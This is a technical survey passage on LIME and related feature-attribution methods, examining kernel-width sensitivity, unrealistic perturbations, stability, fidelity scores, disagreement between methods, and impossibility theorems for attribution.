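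Suppose the model multiplies column $j$ by a slope $a_j$. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, with enough copies, the LIME weight of that column approaches

$$\beta_j=\frac{-a_j\,\theta_j}{\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)}=a_j\,\bigl(m_j^{\text{in}}-m_j^{\text{out}}\bigr)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the share of the total weight on copies whose value stays in the bin, and $\theta_j$ depends on where the bin lies among the weighted copies. The right-hand side is the same quantity written as the slope times the gap between the column's average value inside the bin, $m_j^{\text{in}}$, and its average outside, $m_j^{\text{out}}$.

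In this setting, LIME gives weights close to zero to columns that the model ignores, so its explanations do not show false dependencies. But the gap between weight and slope differs from column to column. For a model that computed $10x_1-10x_2$ and ignored eight other columns, the weights were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes have the same size. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the weight of $x_2$ disappeared, while $x_1$ kept a nonzero weight.

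For example, suppose a column has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a slope of 10, and the original value is 0.5, which falls in the bin from 0 to 0.67. The formula gives a weight of +1.3 at a kernel width of 1, zero at 0.70, and −1.1 at 0.5. At a width of 0.5, the kernel favours copies near the original value, and those that leave the bin mostly leave it upwards. The copies outside the bin average 0.46, against 0.35 for those inside, so being in the bin lowers the output on average. The weight correctly measures this difference between copies inside and outside the bin, but few readers would expect it to measure that.

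Whether a weight switches off depends on how LIME measures distance. Garreau and von Luxburg used the distance between the actual values, whereas the software's default counts only the columns whose values have left their bins. With the default, the kernel treats all values outside a bin alike, so the two averages no longer depend on the width. No weight then switches off for a linear model with independent, normally distributed columns, but the gaps are still unequal. If two columns both have a slope of 10, the one with a value in the second-highest bin gets a weight of 4.3 and the one with a value in the highest bin gets 16.9. An engineer who read these weights as slopes would wrongly conclude that the model is about four times as sensitive to the second column as to the first.

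The kernel width matters again when the model is nonlinear. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) explained a random forest's predictions on German credit data at two kernel widths, one half the other. A fifth of LIME's weights had opposite signs at the two widths. Some of these weights may have been close enough to zero for sampling noise to change their signs, but a loan officer who saw only one explanation could not know that any signs differed in the other.

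### Copies unlike anything the model will meet

LIME calculates its weights from a model's outputs on altered copies of an input, and these copies can be unrealistic. Deleting half the words of a review leaves text that nobody would write, and few training photographs have grey patches. In a table, LIME samples each column separately, so an altered copy of a patient's record can list the patient as both male and pregnant. Training does little to ensure that a model behaves sensibly on such inputs.

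Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, tested whether LIME's altered copies resemble real data. They trained a classifier on the atheism and Christianity posts that Ribeiro and colleagues had used. For each of 717 test posts, they took a set of altered copies and a set of the most similar real posts, and tested statistically whether the two came from the same distribution. With sets of 20, they detected a difference for all 717 posts, and the classifier's outputs on the two sets differed for 515 (72%). With sets of 100, the outputs differed for all but one post.

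These counts show that a difference exists, not that it is large, since a test with more data picks up smaller differences. It is also unsurprising that subsets of one post differ from a collection of other posts. The difference in outputs matters more, because it means LIME fitted its surrogate to behaviour the classifier does not show on similar real posts. Rahnama and Boström found that larger shifts went with a poorer fit only in some cases.

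Unrealistic copies are acceptable for studying how the model's formula responds when one column changes and the others stay fixed, but studying how the model will behave in use requires inputs that could occur. Verification covers a defined domain, so a weight that comes mostly from copies outside that domain is weak evidence for or against the model.

Amoukou and Brunel argue that LIME's sampling can lead to inconsistent explanations because it ignores dependencies between features. These dependencies are often causal. For example, higher income leads to higher savings, so if a copy of a loan application is given a higher income, it should usually have higher savings too to be realistic. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues more broadly that disputes over explanation methods persist because researchers do not try to find the causal model behind the system, meaning a set of equations for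 how each variable depends on its causes. Karimi proves that the true causal model is enough to answer six basic questions about data, models and decisions, and that any other model gets at least one of them wrong.

The second half of that proof assumes that the six questions can distinguish any two causal models, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Karimi also accepts that the true causal model is rarely available. The argument still helps separate two questions that a LIME weight can seem to answer at once. An engineer can answer "What would this model return if the income field were higher?" by running the model, because the model itself is the relevant causal system. To answer "What would happen to this applicant if she earned more?", the engineer also needs to know how income affects everything else on the form.

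Sampling that respects causal links between features seems to improve LIME's fit, at least on some data, but does not by itself produce steady explanations. Ignored causal links may therefore not be the main cause of LIME's failures. CALIME, a variant of LIME, estimates these links from a reference dataset and makes copies of the input that follow them. In *ABLE*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested it on 18 neural networks, covering six tabular datasets and three network designs. The surrogate's average R² rose from 0.50 with LIME to 0.61 with CALIME. But when they added a little noise to the input, CALIME's five most important features changed far more than LIME's did.

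### What repeated runs show

LIME generates altered copies of the input at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) distinguish three sources of uncertainty: the random choice of copies, the choice of settings such as the number of copies and their spread, and variation across inputs in how credible the explanations make the model look.

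More computing can make sampling noise negligible. If two features have true weights of 0.30 and 0.28, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, the weaker feature ranks first in 24% of runs. With 25 times as many perturbed copies of the input, the standard errors fall to 0.004, and the weaker feature ranks first in about one run in 5,000. Using more copies does not show which kernel width or spread to use.

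To study the effect of LIME's settings, Zhang and colleagues built data for which they knew the right answer. A decision tree used three of eight features to divide the inputs into six regions, and within each region a linear rule on three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on these data, ran LIME 100 times on one input from each region, and recorded the top three features each time. For three of the six inputs, LIME mostly picked the features that divide the regions and missed those that determine the label within them. When they made the spread of LIME's perturbed copies ten times smaller for one of these three inputs, LIME found the right local features.

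The dividing features found with the wide setting do affect the model's output across the whole range, but they are the wrong answer to a question about one region. In real use, engineers don't have the list of right answers, so they wouldn't know to try a spread ten times smaller.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a classifier that distinguishes newsgroup posts about electronics from posts about cryptography with 92% accuracy. For one post, LIME chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run, and they judged these words relevant. For another, most of the words it chose were uninformative. A model can have good reasons for one prediction and bad reasons for another, so this difference may not be LIME's fault, but it is a reason to read more than one explanation. Even in the first post, the classifier may have been recognising where the post came from, because Netcom was an internet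 provider. The classifier in Ribeiro and colleagues' study relied on "Posting" and "Host" in much the same way.

Zhang and colleagues' last case is a model that imitates COMPAS, a commercial system for scoring the risk that a defendant will reoffend. LIME chose nearly the same features in every run, and it chose the same ones, including race and age, for both of the high-risk defendants they examined. They considered the explanations trustworthy because of this consistency, and sensibly recommended investigating the real system further. But the consistency shows only that LIME had made enough copies and that the two inputs had similar explanations.

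### Better copies and steadier fits

Researchers have proposed dozens of LIME variants to address these problems. Among those surveyed by Knab and colleagues, DLIME replaces random copies with real records from the same cluster of training data, which removes the randomness. BayLIME adds prior knowledge to the regression, and OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances stability against fit. S-LIME, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2021, estimates how many copies a stable explanation needs. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of the variants they surveyed, and many papers compare a new variant only with the original LIME, so it is hard to tell which works best.

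Gaudel and colleagues proposed a method, also called s-LIME (the "s" is for "smoothed"), to address the collapse at narrow widths. It makes small partial changes, such as darkening a patch slightly where LIME would blank it out. The width controls the size of these changes, and all the copies count equally. As the width approaches zero, the explanation's weights approach the model's true slopes at the input. The table gives average R² for some of the models they tested, with each method at its best width.

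| Data and model | LIME | s-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Compas, logistic regression | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Compas, random forest | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Diabetes, neural network | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Cifar10 images, AlexNet | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| MNIST images, VGG16 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Some of this gain comes from measuring the fit over a smaller region, where any smooth model is nearly straight, so Gaudel and colleagues also tested whether the explanations included the features that simple models use. For the logistic regression on Compas data, LIME found 52% of them and s-LIME found all of them. For a decision tree on the same data, both methods found about 65%. The slope of a tree is zero almost everywhere, so smaller steps cannot help. s-LIME also does not work on text, because a word is either kept or deleted, with nothing in between. The user still has to choose a width, and the best widths for three inputs to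 the same neural network ranged from 0.0001 to 0.02.

If an input lies far from the decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes, nearly all of LIME's copies may get the same prediction and reveal little about what would change it. Khadka and colleagues' method, ABLE (Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation), instead starts with 150 points very close to the input and searches from each one for the smallest alteration that flips the prediction. From the flipped point, it searches for the smallest alteration that flips the prediction back. The two results lie just on either side of the boundary, and ABLE fits a linear classifier to all such pairs.

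The next table gives averages over the 18 networks. Stability is the overlap between the five most important features before and after a small change to the input, where 1 means the two lists are the same. GLIME uses the kernel to choose the copies, so fewer of them have almost no weight.

| Method | R² | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 |
| CALIME | 0.612 | 0.435 |
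| ABLE, using the network's gradients (PGD) | 0.906 | 0.915 |
| ABLE, using only the network's outputs | 0.831 | 0.901 |

The improvement in stability is modest. The gain in R² looks much larger, but Khadka and colleagues scored each method on points from its own neighbourhood, and ABLE's is small, so the scores do not show how the surrogates would compare on the same inputs. ABLE's weights also have a different meaning, because they describe the nearest place where the prediction would change. This is useful to a rejected loan applicant but less useful to someone who wants to know what drives the output at the input itself.

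Amoukou and Brunel's method, R-LOCO, explains groups of records rather than single points. For each record in a dataset, it measures how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature. It then groups records for which the same features matter and averages these measurements within each group. It explains a new input with the averages from the closest group.

They tested it on functions with known answers, the simplest of which is

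$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x_1+x_2 & \text{if } x_6\le 0\\ x_3+x_4 & \text{if } x_6>0\end{cases}$$

For an input with a negative $x_6$, only $x_1$ and $x_2$ enter the sum. Excluding $x_6$, R-LOCO's top two features were correct 97% of the time, compared with 53% for LIME and 41% for SHAP. A method that identified the four features that matter somewhere, but not where each one matters, would score 50%.

SHAP does poorly because of its averaging. When $x_6$ is negative and all the features vary evenly between −1 and 1, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is $\tfrac34x_1$ and that of $x_3$ is $\tfrac14x_3$, because half of the orders in which SHAP adds the features put $x_3$ before $x_6$. If $x_1$ is 0.2 and $x_3$ is 0.9, SHAP assigns 0.225 to $x_3$ and 0.15 to $x_1$, even though $x_1$ is the feature in use. LIME has a similar problem because $x_6$ is on the other side of zero in many of its copies.

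On the hardest test function, which multiplies features together, R-LOCO was right 67% of the time and LIME 44%. Amoukou and Brunel built the test functions out of regions, which favours a method that looks for regions. They also show that the basic method fails when $f(x)=x_2$ for positive $x_1$ and $-x_2$ for negative $x_1$. Both features matter equally in both regions, so R-LOCO cannot separate the two. R-LOCO's scores have no sign, so they do not show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. To measure the losses, it trains new models with and without each feature, so the result describes those models as well as the one under examination.

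### Whether a stable explanation is a correct one

A method that returned the same list of features for every input would be perfectly stable but useless. LIME came close to this in tests by Khadka and colleagues. On credit data with one of the network designs, it had a stability of 1.000, meaning that small changes to the input never altered its top five features, but its R² was only 0.385. CALIME showed the opposite combination on breast cancer data, with an R² of 0.911 and a stability of 0.357 for one network, perhaps because many of the 30 measurements carry nearly the same information and can replace one another.

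Some of the repairs make explanations stable in ways that have little to do with the model. DLIME gives the same explanation every time because it removes the random step, but it also repeats any bias in its choice of neighbours. A strong prior in BayLIME steadies the weights by pulling them towards what the user already believed. R-LOCO gives all the inputs in a group the same explanation, even if the model treats them differently.

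Running LIME several times is still worthwhile, since it takes little compute and shows which features appear in the explanation only by chance. Changes in the explanation between neighbouring inputs are harder to judge. In the function above, the features that matter switch from $x_1$ and $x_2$ to $x_3$ and $x_4$ as $x_6$ passes zero, so an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong on at least one side.

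## Whether the explanation matches the model

A stable explanation can still misdescribe the model, so its accuracy needs a separate test. Researchers call this accuracy fidelity or faithfulness, and they use both words for three different properties: whether the surrogate predicts the model's outputs, whether the explanation lists the features that the model uses, and whether it gives each feature's effect the right size and sign.

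The first question is about fidelity in the strict sense, and it has an answer only for a stated region. For a model $f$ and a surrogate $g$, a common measure is R², which in full is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2}{\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-\bar f\bigr)^2}$$

The closeness weights $\pi(z)$ of the altered copies define the region, and $\bar f$ is the weighted average of the model's outputs. For the second question, let $T$ be the set of features that the model uses for this input and $S$ the set that the explanation lists. Recall is the share of features in $T$ that are also in $S$, $|S\cap T|/|T|$. Answering the third question requires knowing the true contribution of every feature, which in turn requires an agreed definition of "contribution".

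A surrogate can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a lending model uses only annual income, and the application form also records monthly income. A surrogate that uses only monthly income can reproduce the model's outputs perfectly for real applicants, yet its recall is zero because the model doesn't use that feature. Or suppose a model computes $3x_1-2x_2$ in a region where $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The surrogate $3x_1+2x_2$ has perfect recall and an R² of 0.98, but the sign of $x_2$ is wrong. LIME's regression would avoid this error if it had enough copies, but someone who saw only the recall and R² could not rule it out.

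### Small models with known features

The evidence most favourable to LIME comes from models simple enough to inspect directly. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on 1,600 reviews of books or DVDs, and limited each model to at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words each prediction depended on. They then ran LIME on 400 other reviews, with ten words per explanation. On average, the explanations included over 90% of the words the model had used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

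A method simpler than LIME, which removed the most influential words one at a time, did much worse on the decision trees because removing a single word often left a tree's output unchanged. LIME removes many words at once, so it can detect words that matter only when others are missing.

Recall does not penalize an explanation for including irrelevant words. If a decision tree used three words to classify a review, a ten-word explanation that included those three would score 100%, even though the other seven were irrelevant. Reversing the sign of every weight in the explanation would not lower the score either. The test models, like LIME's surrogate, used the presence of individual words, so they were easier to explain than a network that processes words in context.

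Ribeiro and colleagues also tested the surrogate's predictions. They labelled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and checked whether the surrogate could predict when removing them would change the model's decision. LIME beat three other methods on four kinds of model, including random forests of 1,000 trees. This is good evidence that LIME's weights carry information about the model, at least for text and for the kind of changes LIME makes.

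### Models with known contributions

To test size and sign, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, built models whose outputs are sums of separate terms:

$$F(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j\bigl(x_{D_j}\bigr)$$

Each term $f_j$ depends only on the features in a set $D_j$, and its value is the true contribution of that set. A term may be highly nonlinear and combine several features.

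LIME returns one number per feature, so no single number corresponds to a joint term, which depends on several features. Carmichael and Scheirer solved this by grouping features that share a term. If a model has one term for $x_1$ and a joint term for $x_2$ and $x_3$, they compare LIME's number for $x_1$ with the first term and the sum of its numbers for $x_2$ and $x_3$ with the joint term. This comparison is lenient because it checks only the sum. If the joint term is 5, the numbers 9 and −4 count as an exact match.

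One test used 2,000 generated formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features and interactions of up to three features. For every method, the disagreement between explanation and truth grew with the number of features and with the number and size of the interactions. LIME produced explanations for only 39% of the formulas, compared with 91% for SHAP. It typically failed on formulas that accept a narrow range of values, because its altered copies of the input were invalid. The large formulas LIME could explain were simple, which made its average error appear to fall as features were added.

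Carmichael and Scheirer also trained additive models on real data. Some were generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up smooth curves fitted to the features, and others added up the outputs of small neural networks. The table gives the average cosine distance between the explained and the true contributions. A distance of 0 means the explained contributions have the right signs and proportions, and 2 means they point in exactly the opposite direction. Random numbers with random signs would average 1.

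| Data | Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | GAM | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | neural networks | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS reoffending | GAM | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS reoffending | neural networks | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO credit | GAM | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO credit | neural networks | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| MNIST digits | convolutional network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

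LIME's contributions for the GAM on the FICO credit data were hardly better than random numbers, but its contributions for the COMPAS networks were close to the true values.

The test's design almost guarantees SHAP's success. When a model is a sum of separate terms, the exact Shapley values of the features in one group add up to that group's output minus its average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing. SHAP's remaining errors come from shortcuts in the computation, such as summarising the background data.

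The same design also puts LIME at a disadvantage. LIME's weights are slopes, and the test multiplies each slope by the feature's value to get a contribution. Suppose a feature contributes $9-x^2$ to the output and its value is 1, so its true contribution is 8. The best linear surrogate near that point is $10-2x$. The test takes LIME's contribution to be −2, which has the wrong size and sign, although the slope correctly describes the effect of a small increase in $x$. LIME's errors in the table therefore come partly from poor fits and partly from treating slope times value as a contribution. Both will mislead a user who reads the weights as contributions.

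Some of the errors would matter in an audit. One feature in the Boston data is calculated from the share of Black residents in each town. For the neural networks, LIME captured only the average contribution of this feature and missed how it varied between towns. Its typical error was three times the interquartile range of the true contributions, while SHAP's was about an eighth of that range. In LIME's worst explanation of the Boston GAM, several contributions had the wrong sign.

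Carmichael and Scheirer used LIME's default settings, except that they gave it the columns as numbers and let it list every feature. Better settings might have reduced the errors, but the researchers point out that users in practice may adjust the settings until the explanation looks right. An earlier version of the study, *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021), acknowledges that the test can expose a poor method but cannot prove that a method is faithful for all models.

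### Scoring a single explanation

Users rarely know how much each feature contributes to a real model's output, so they need scores that require only queries to the model. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (2021) introduced LEAF (Local Explanation evAluation Framework), a software toolkit that calculates four such scores for an explanation with a chosen number of features, $K$.

Local fidelity measures how well the surrogate classifies altered copies of the input. Local concordance looks only at the input itself and equals $\max(0,\,1-|f(x)-g(x)|)$, where $g$ keeps just the $K$ features that the user sees. Reiteration similarity is the average overlap between the features listed in repeated runs. The fourth score, prescriptivity, measures whether the explanation works as a recipe for changing the model's decision. LEAF finds the nearest point $x'$ at which the surrogate's output is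 exactly ½, and then runs the model there:

$$\text{prescriptivity}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{|f(x')-\tfrac12|}{\tfrac12}\right)$$

In one example, a model gave a fictional 49-year-old smoker a heart risk of 0.81. The recipe from the SHAP explanation changed three features, including lowering her systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5, and the model's output fell to about 0.49. The prescriptivity was therefore about 0.98. The example was a hand-picked success, and the recipe shows how to change the model's output, not how to improve the patient's health.

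The toolkit's main example compares LIME and SHAP on a random forest that uses ten features to predict whether someone frequently uses caffeine. For one person, the forest gave a probability of 0.72. When limited to four features each, the two methods listed different features. LIME had higher local fidelity (0.762 against 0.375), but SHAP scored better on the other three measures, including local concordance (0.949 against 0.78). SHAP's four contributions added up to 0.67, not 0.72, because they are guaranteed to add up exactly to the prediction only when the user sees every feature.

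LIME's lead on local fidelity is unsurprising because it chooses its surrogate to fit altered copies of this kind. SHAP's lead on the other scores depends partly on the small number of features. With more than 11 features, the standard software uses only a sample of the possible feature combinations, and SHAP was generally no more stable than LIME.

Local fidelity also varied with the type of model. On the caffeine data, the two most accurate classifiers, a support vector machine (93% accuracy) and a neural network (90%), had very poor local fidelity with every explanation method tested. Linear models had high local fidelity but only about 58% accuracy, and they can be interpreted without LIME. Random forests were a partial exception, with 79% accuracy and high local fidelity under LIME.

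### Using an explanation to predict

People often read an explanation as a reason that would apply to anyone in the same position. If a bank tells an applicant that it rejected them because of low income and low savings, the applicant will expect it to reject others with low income and low savings too. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, tested whether LIME explanations apply to other applicants. Their model was a set of if-then rules that rejects anyone who satisfies at least one of them. They converted LIME's output into conditions of the same form and used the collected explanations to predict the model's decisions on new applicants.

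The false positive rate is the share of applicants the model does not reject whom the explanations would reject. It was 19.78% on the FICO credit data, 15.71% on German credit data and 3.33% on a set of loan applications. Explanations taken from the model's own rules had a rate of zero on all three datasets.

This is a demanding use of LIME, because LIME does not ensure that the conditions it lists are enough to cause a rejection. Zhong and colleagues pooled the explanations and counted an applicant as rejected if they matched any one of them, so the rates do not give the error of a typical explanation. The rates still show the risk of reading LIME's output as a policy.

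An explanation can be misleading even if its false positive rate is zero. Zhong and colleagues wanted lenders to be able to explain decisions without revealing their models, so their method adds conditions to the rule that applied. If the model rejects everyone with an income below 5,000, the explanation might be "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under". Everyone who matches this description is rejected, but a 19-year-old applicant could easily conclude that age had counted, even though age is not part of the model's rule.

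### When methods disagree

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) uses four methods to explain one prediction of diabetes by a neural network. The simplest method, which uses the network's slopes at the input, ranked a family-history score as the most important feature. The other three gave glucose a large weight towards diabetes. The patient's body mass index (BMI) of 31.3 counted towards diabetes in LIME's explanation and against it in SHAP's. A doctor who saw only one of these two explanations would have no warning that another popular method gave BMI the opposite sign.

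Carmichael and Scheirer summarise evidence that explanations often disagree and that practitioners have no principled way to choose between them. Krishna, Han and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in a 2022 study of how practitioners deal with it.

The amount of disagreement depends on how one measures it. Suppose one method ranks income first (+), debt second (−) and age third (+), while another ranks income first (+), age second (+) and debt third (+). Four of the measures from the 2022 study give different results for this pair:

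| Measure | What must match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | the features listed | 100% |
| Sign agreement | feature and sign | 67% |
| Rank agreement | feature and position | 33% |
| Signed rank agreement | feature, sign and position | 33% |

Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. For a linear model, a version of LIME that keeps the columns as numbers returns each feature's slope $a_i$. SHAP returns $a_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average, so a feature with an average value gets zero however steep its slope. If two independent, normally distributed features have the same spread and slopes $a_1>a_2>0$, LIME always ranks the first feature higher. SHAP ranks the second higher on a share of inputs equal to

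$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{a_2}{a_1}$$

The two methods choose different top features for 30% of inputs when the first slope is twice the second, and for 43% when it is only a quarter larger. These figures are for a simple model with no interactions, and they assume no sampling noise or error by either method.

The sensible response is to decide which question matters and test the model on it. In the diabetes case, an engineer could raise the BMI slightly and see whether the predicted risk goes up, which is close to what LIME measures. Replacing the BMI with the average value would be closer to SHAP's comparison. Choosing the explanation that looks more reasonable, or the more familiar method, answers neither question.

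Explanation methods can agree and still be wrong about the model. For the XOR model, SHAP and an equally weighted LIME both gave scores of zero to the two words that determined the output.

### Whether one score can certify an explanation

Researchers have not settled on a standard score. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed measures for the evaluation of explainable AI (VXAI) that can be calculated without human judges. They found 362 publications that had proposed such measures and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Eighteen groups directly address fidelity, meaning whether an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. The rest cover other qualities, such as brevity, stability and computing time.

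There is no accepted way to measure fidelity, few of the measures have a threshold for a good score, and researchers do not agree on how to combine several scores into one. The most common approaches also have known weaknesses:

| Approach | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Known or annotated answers | compares the explanation with features that should matter | the model may not use those features |
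| Changing important features | alters the top-ranked features and measures the change in output | a redundant feature can be altered with no effect |
| Retraining | trains the model again without the top-ranked features | the new model may work differently |
| Readable models | compares the explanation with a model whose workings are known | the result may not carry over to other models |

The first weakness can make a faithful explanation score worse than an unfaithful one. If a model recognises wolves by the snow behind them, a faithful explanation highlights the snow and scores badly against a person's outline of the animal, while an unfaithful explanation that highlights the wolf scores well. Inspecting explanations by eye has the same problem. When one looks strange, the model may be bad, or the explanation may misrepresent a good model.

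Scores can also favour the method that optimises them, as local fidelity favours LIME. Rawal and colleagues make a similar point about PGI, a popular score that measures how much the model's output changes when the top-ranked features are altered. The alterations can be chosen so that PGI matches LIME or SHAP exactly, which gives that method a perfect score. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend using several complementary measures with different reasonable settings, and comparing the results with those of random explanations. This comparison at least shows whether a fidelity of 0.7, for example, is better than random explanations would achieve.

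Rawal and colleagues propose a different kind of score, AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation), which uses only real records. For each record, AXE finds the $k$ most similar records in the dataset, comparing only the $n$ features that the explanation ranks highest. It then predicts the model's output for the original record from the model's outputs for these neighbours. The score is the share of these predictions that are correct. An explanation scores well if its top features are enough to predict the model's output.

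One test of AXE used models built to fool LIME or SHAP. These models based their decisions on race or sex when given real records, but behaved differently on artificial copies so that LIME or SHAP would rank a harmless feature first. A useful score should rate an explanation that ranks race or sex first above one that ranks the harmless feature first. For a model designed to fool LIME on German credit data, AXE scored the correct explanation 1.00 and the false one 0.68, while PGI scored the correct one 0.032 and the false one 0.148. Across ten such comparisons, AXE rated the correct explanation higher in all ten, PGI in seven, and a related score, which alters the features ranked as unimportant, in three.

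This is an advantage over scores that rely on artificial copies, but the test was easy in another respect, because each model used a single feature on real records. AXE measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses it. In the lending example, an explanation that listed monthly income would get the same score as one that listed annual income, although the model uses only one of them. If a postcode predicted race almost perfectly, AXE could hardly distinguish a model that uses race from one that uses the postcode. Rawal and colleagues also rank features by the size of their weights alone, so reversing every sign in an explanation would not change its AXE score.

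## What can be inferred from a set of weights

Users often want to draw conclusions that even a correctly computed attribution doesn't support. When an attribution shows that temperature contributed to a good yield forecast, a farmer will probably want to know whether a warmer season would be better still. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) treated this kind of inference as a statistical test, with the attribution as the evidence, and proved that for a family of methods that includes SHAP, the test can be no better than guessing.

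Their result applies to three common uses of explanations: working out how a model behaves near an input, finding spurious features, and telling a person what to change to get a better decision (recourse). All three depend on what the model would return if a feature had a different value.

### An attribution as evidence in a test

Suppose the user wants to know whether raising one feature slightly raises the model's output. Let $\mathcal F_1$ be the set of models for which it does, and $\mathcal F_0$ the set for which it lowers the output. The user sees the attribution $\Phi(f)$ of a model $f$ at one input and answers "yes" with probability $h(\Phi(f))$. Under a simple rule such as "yes if the feature's number is positive", this probability is always 0 or 1. The quality of the rule depends on

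$$\text{sensitivity}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_1}h(\Phi(f)),\qquad \text{specificity}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_0}\bigl[1-h(\Phi(f))\bigr]$$

Sensitivity is the probability of answering "yes" when "yes" is correct, and specificity is the probability of answering "no" when "no" is correct. The "inf" takes the lowest value of each over all the models in the set. A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets ½ for both, and one who always answers "yes" gets a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Guessing always gives a sum of 1, so the attribution helps, in this worst-case sense, only if it raises the sum above 1.

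### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the numbers assigned to the features, called attributions, add up to the model's output minus its average output over some baseline inputs. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. Linearity means that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the attributions for each model. If a model is a sum of terms that each use one feature, each feature's attribution comes from its own term.

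SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that averages the model's slope along a straight line from a reference input to the explained one, then multiplies by how far each feature moved. For a model $f(x)=\sum_j g_j(x_j)$, the two properties together give

$$\Phi_j=g_j(x_j)-\mathbb E\bigl[g_j(X_j)\bigr]$$

where the average runs over the baseline inputs $X$. The number depends on how high the curve $g_j$ is at the input and how high it is on average. The slope at the input does not enter.

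Two assumptions complete the premises. The class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input does not settle its behaviour elsewhere, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. The baseline must also reach beyond the small region that the user is asking about. Under these conditions, every rule $h$ for reading the attribution has

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

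The proof uses two models with the same attribution that behave in opposite ways near the input. For example, two models might predict a crop's yield from temperature. Both quantities are scaled from 0 to 1, and each model's predictions follow straight lines between the values below.

| Temperature | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield, model A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Yield, model B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |

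At a temperature of 0.5, both models predict a yield of 0.7. Both average 0.42 if all temperatures are equally likely, so SHAP gives temperature +0.28 in each case. Integrated Gradients, starting from a temperature of 0, gives it +0.7 in each case. But raising the temperature slightly increases the yield under model A and decreases it under model B.

Any rule for reading the attribution must answer "yes" with the same probability $p$ for models A and B, so its sensitivity is at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1-p$. The same argument works with more features as long as both models depend on all the other features in the same way.

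Both models are ordinary. Each has one best temperature, and they differ only in what that temperature is. Other pairs are more contrived. For example, if nearly all the baseline inputs were close to the explained one, the models might have to give extreme outputs on the others for their averages to match.

### Where LIME stands

The theorem does not apply to LIME because LIME is not complete. LIME's weights can contain information about slopes that is missing from SHAP's numbers. If LIME keeps temperature as a number and spreads its altered copies evenly on both sides of 0.5, it gives temperature a positive weight for model A and a negative one for model B at any kernel width.

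The software's default for tables works less well here. It records only whether the temperature stays in the original bin, which runs from 0.25 to 0.5. If values are spread evenly within the bins, the weight is +0.18 for model A and +0.36 for model B. A user who took a positive weight as a sign that more warmth increases yield would be more confident of this for model B, where it is false.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested LIME and other methods on eight datasets, some of tables and some of images, with ten networks trained on each dataset. LIME sometimes beat guessing on the tables, but every method stayed close to guessing on the images.

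The version of LIME tested adds normally distributed noise to the input and fits the weights by ridge regression, so the good results on tabular data may not hold for the default software, which sorts feature values into bins. The image results are also hard to apply to LIME as people use it, because the experiments treated each pixel as a feature, whereas LIME normally switches off whole patches. A single pixel rarely matters much by itself, so a method might do better on the patches of a dog's face than on its pixels.

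### Whether real models are worst cases

A theorem about the worst model in a class does not give the error rate on the models that engineers train. Christoph Molnar, who writes about interpretable machine learning, argues more broadly in Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* that a method can mislead in some scenario and still do more good than harm. In Molnar's experience, different methods usually give a coherent picture of the same model. Molnar accepts that this is anecdotal and that measuring the net benefit would take a representative sample of real applications.

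Molnar also offers a theoretical defence. For a linear model, a plot of a feature's SHAP values against the feature's values is a straight line whose slope is the feature's coefficient. For an additive model, the same plot traces the feature's curve. In the crop example, a plot over many temperatures would show where the two peaks are. But the plot uses explanations of many inputs, while the theorem concerns a user who has the explanation of only one.

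There is also direct evidence that attributions work on real models for some purposes. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested LIME and two versions of SHAP on models that make decisions from text. The tests measured how much the output changed when the top-ranked words were deleted, how well those words alone preserved it, and how it changed as words were removed one after another. All three methods consistently beat random rankings, and they also beat a simpler method that deletes one word at a time.

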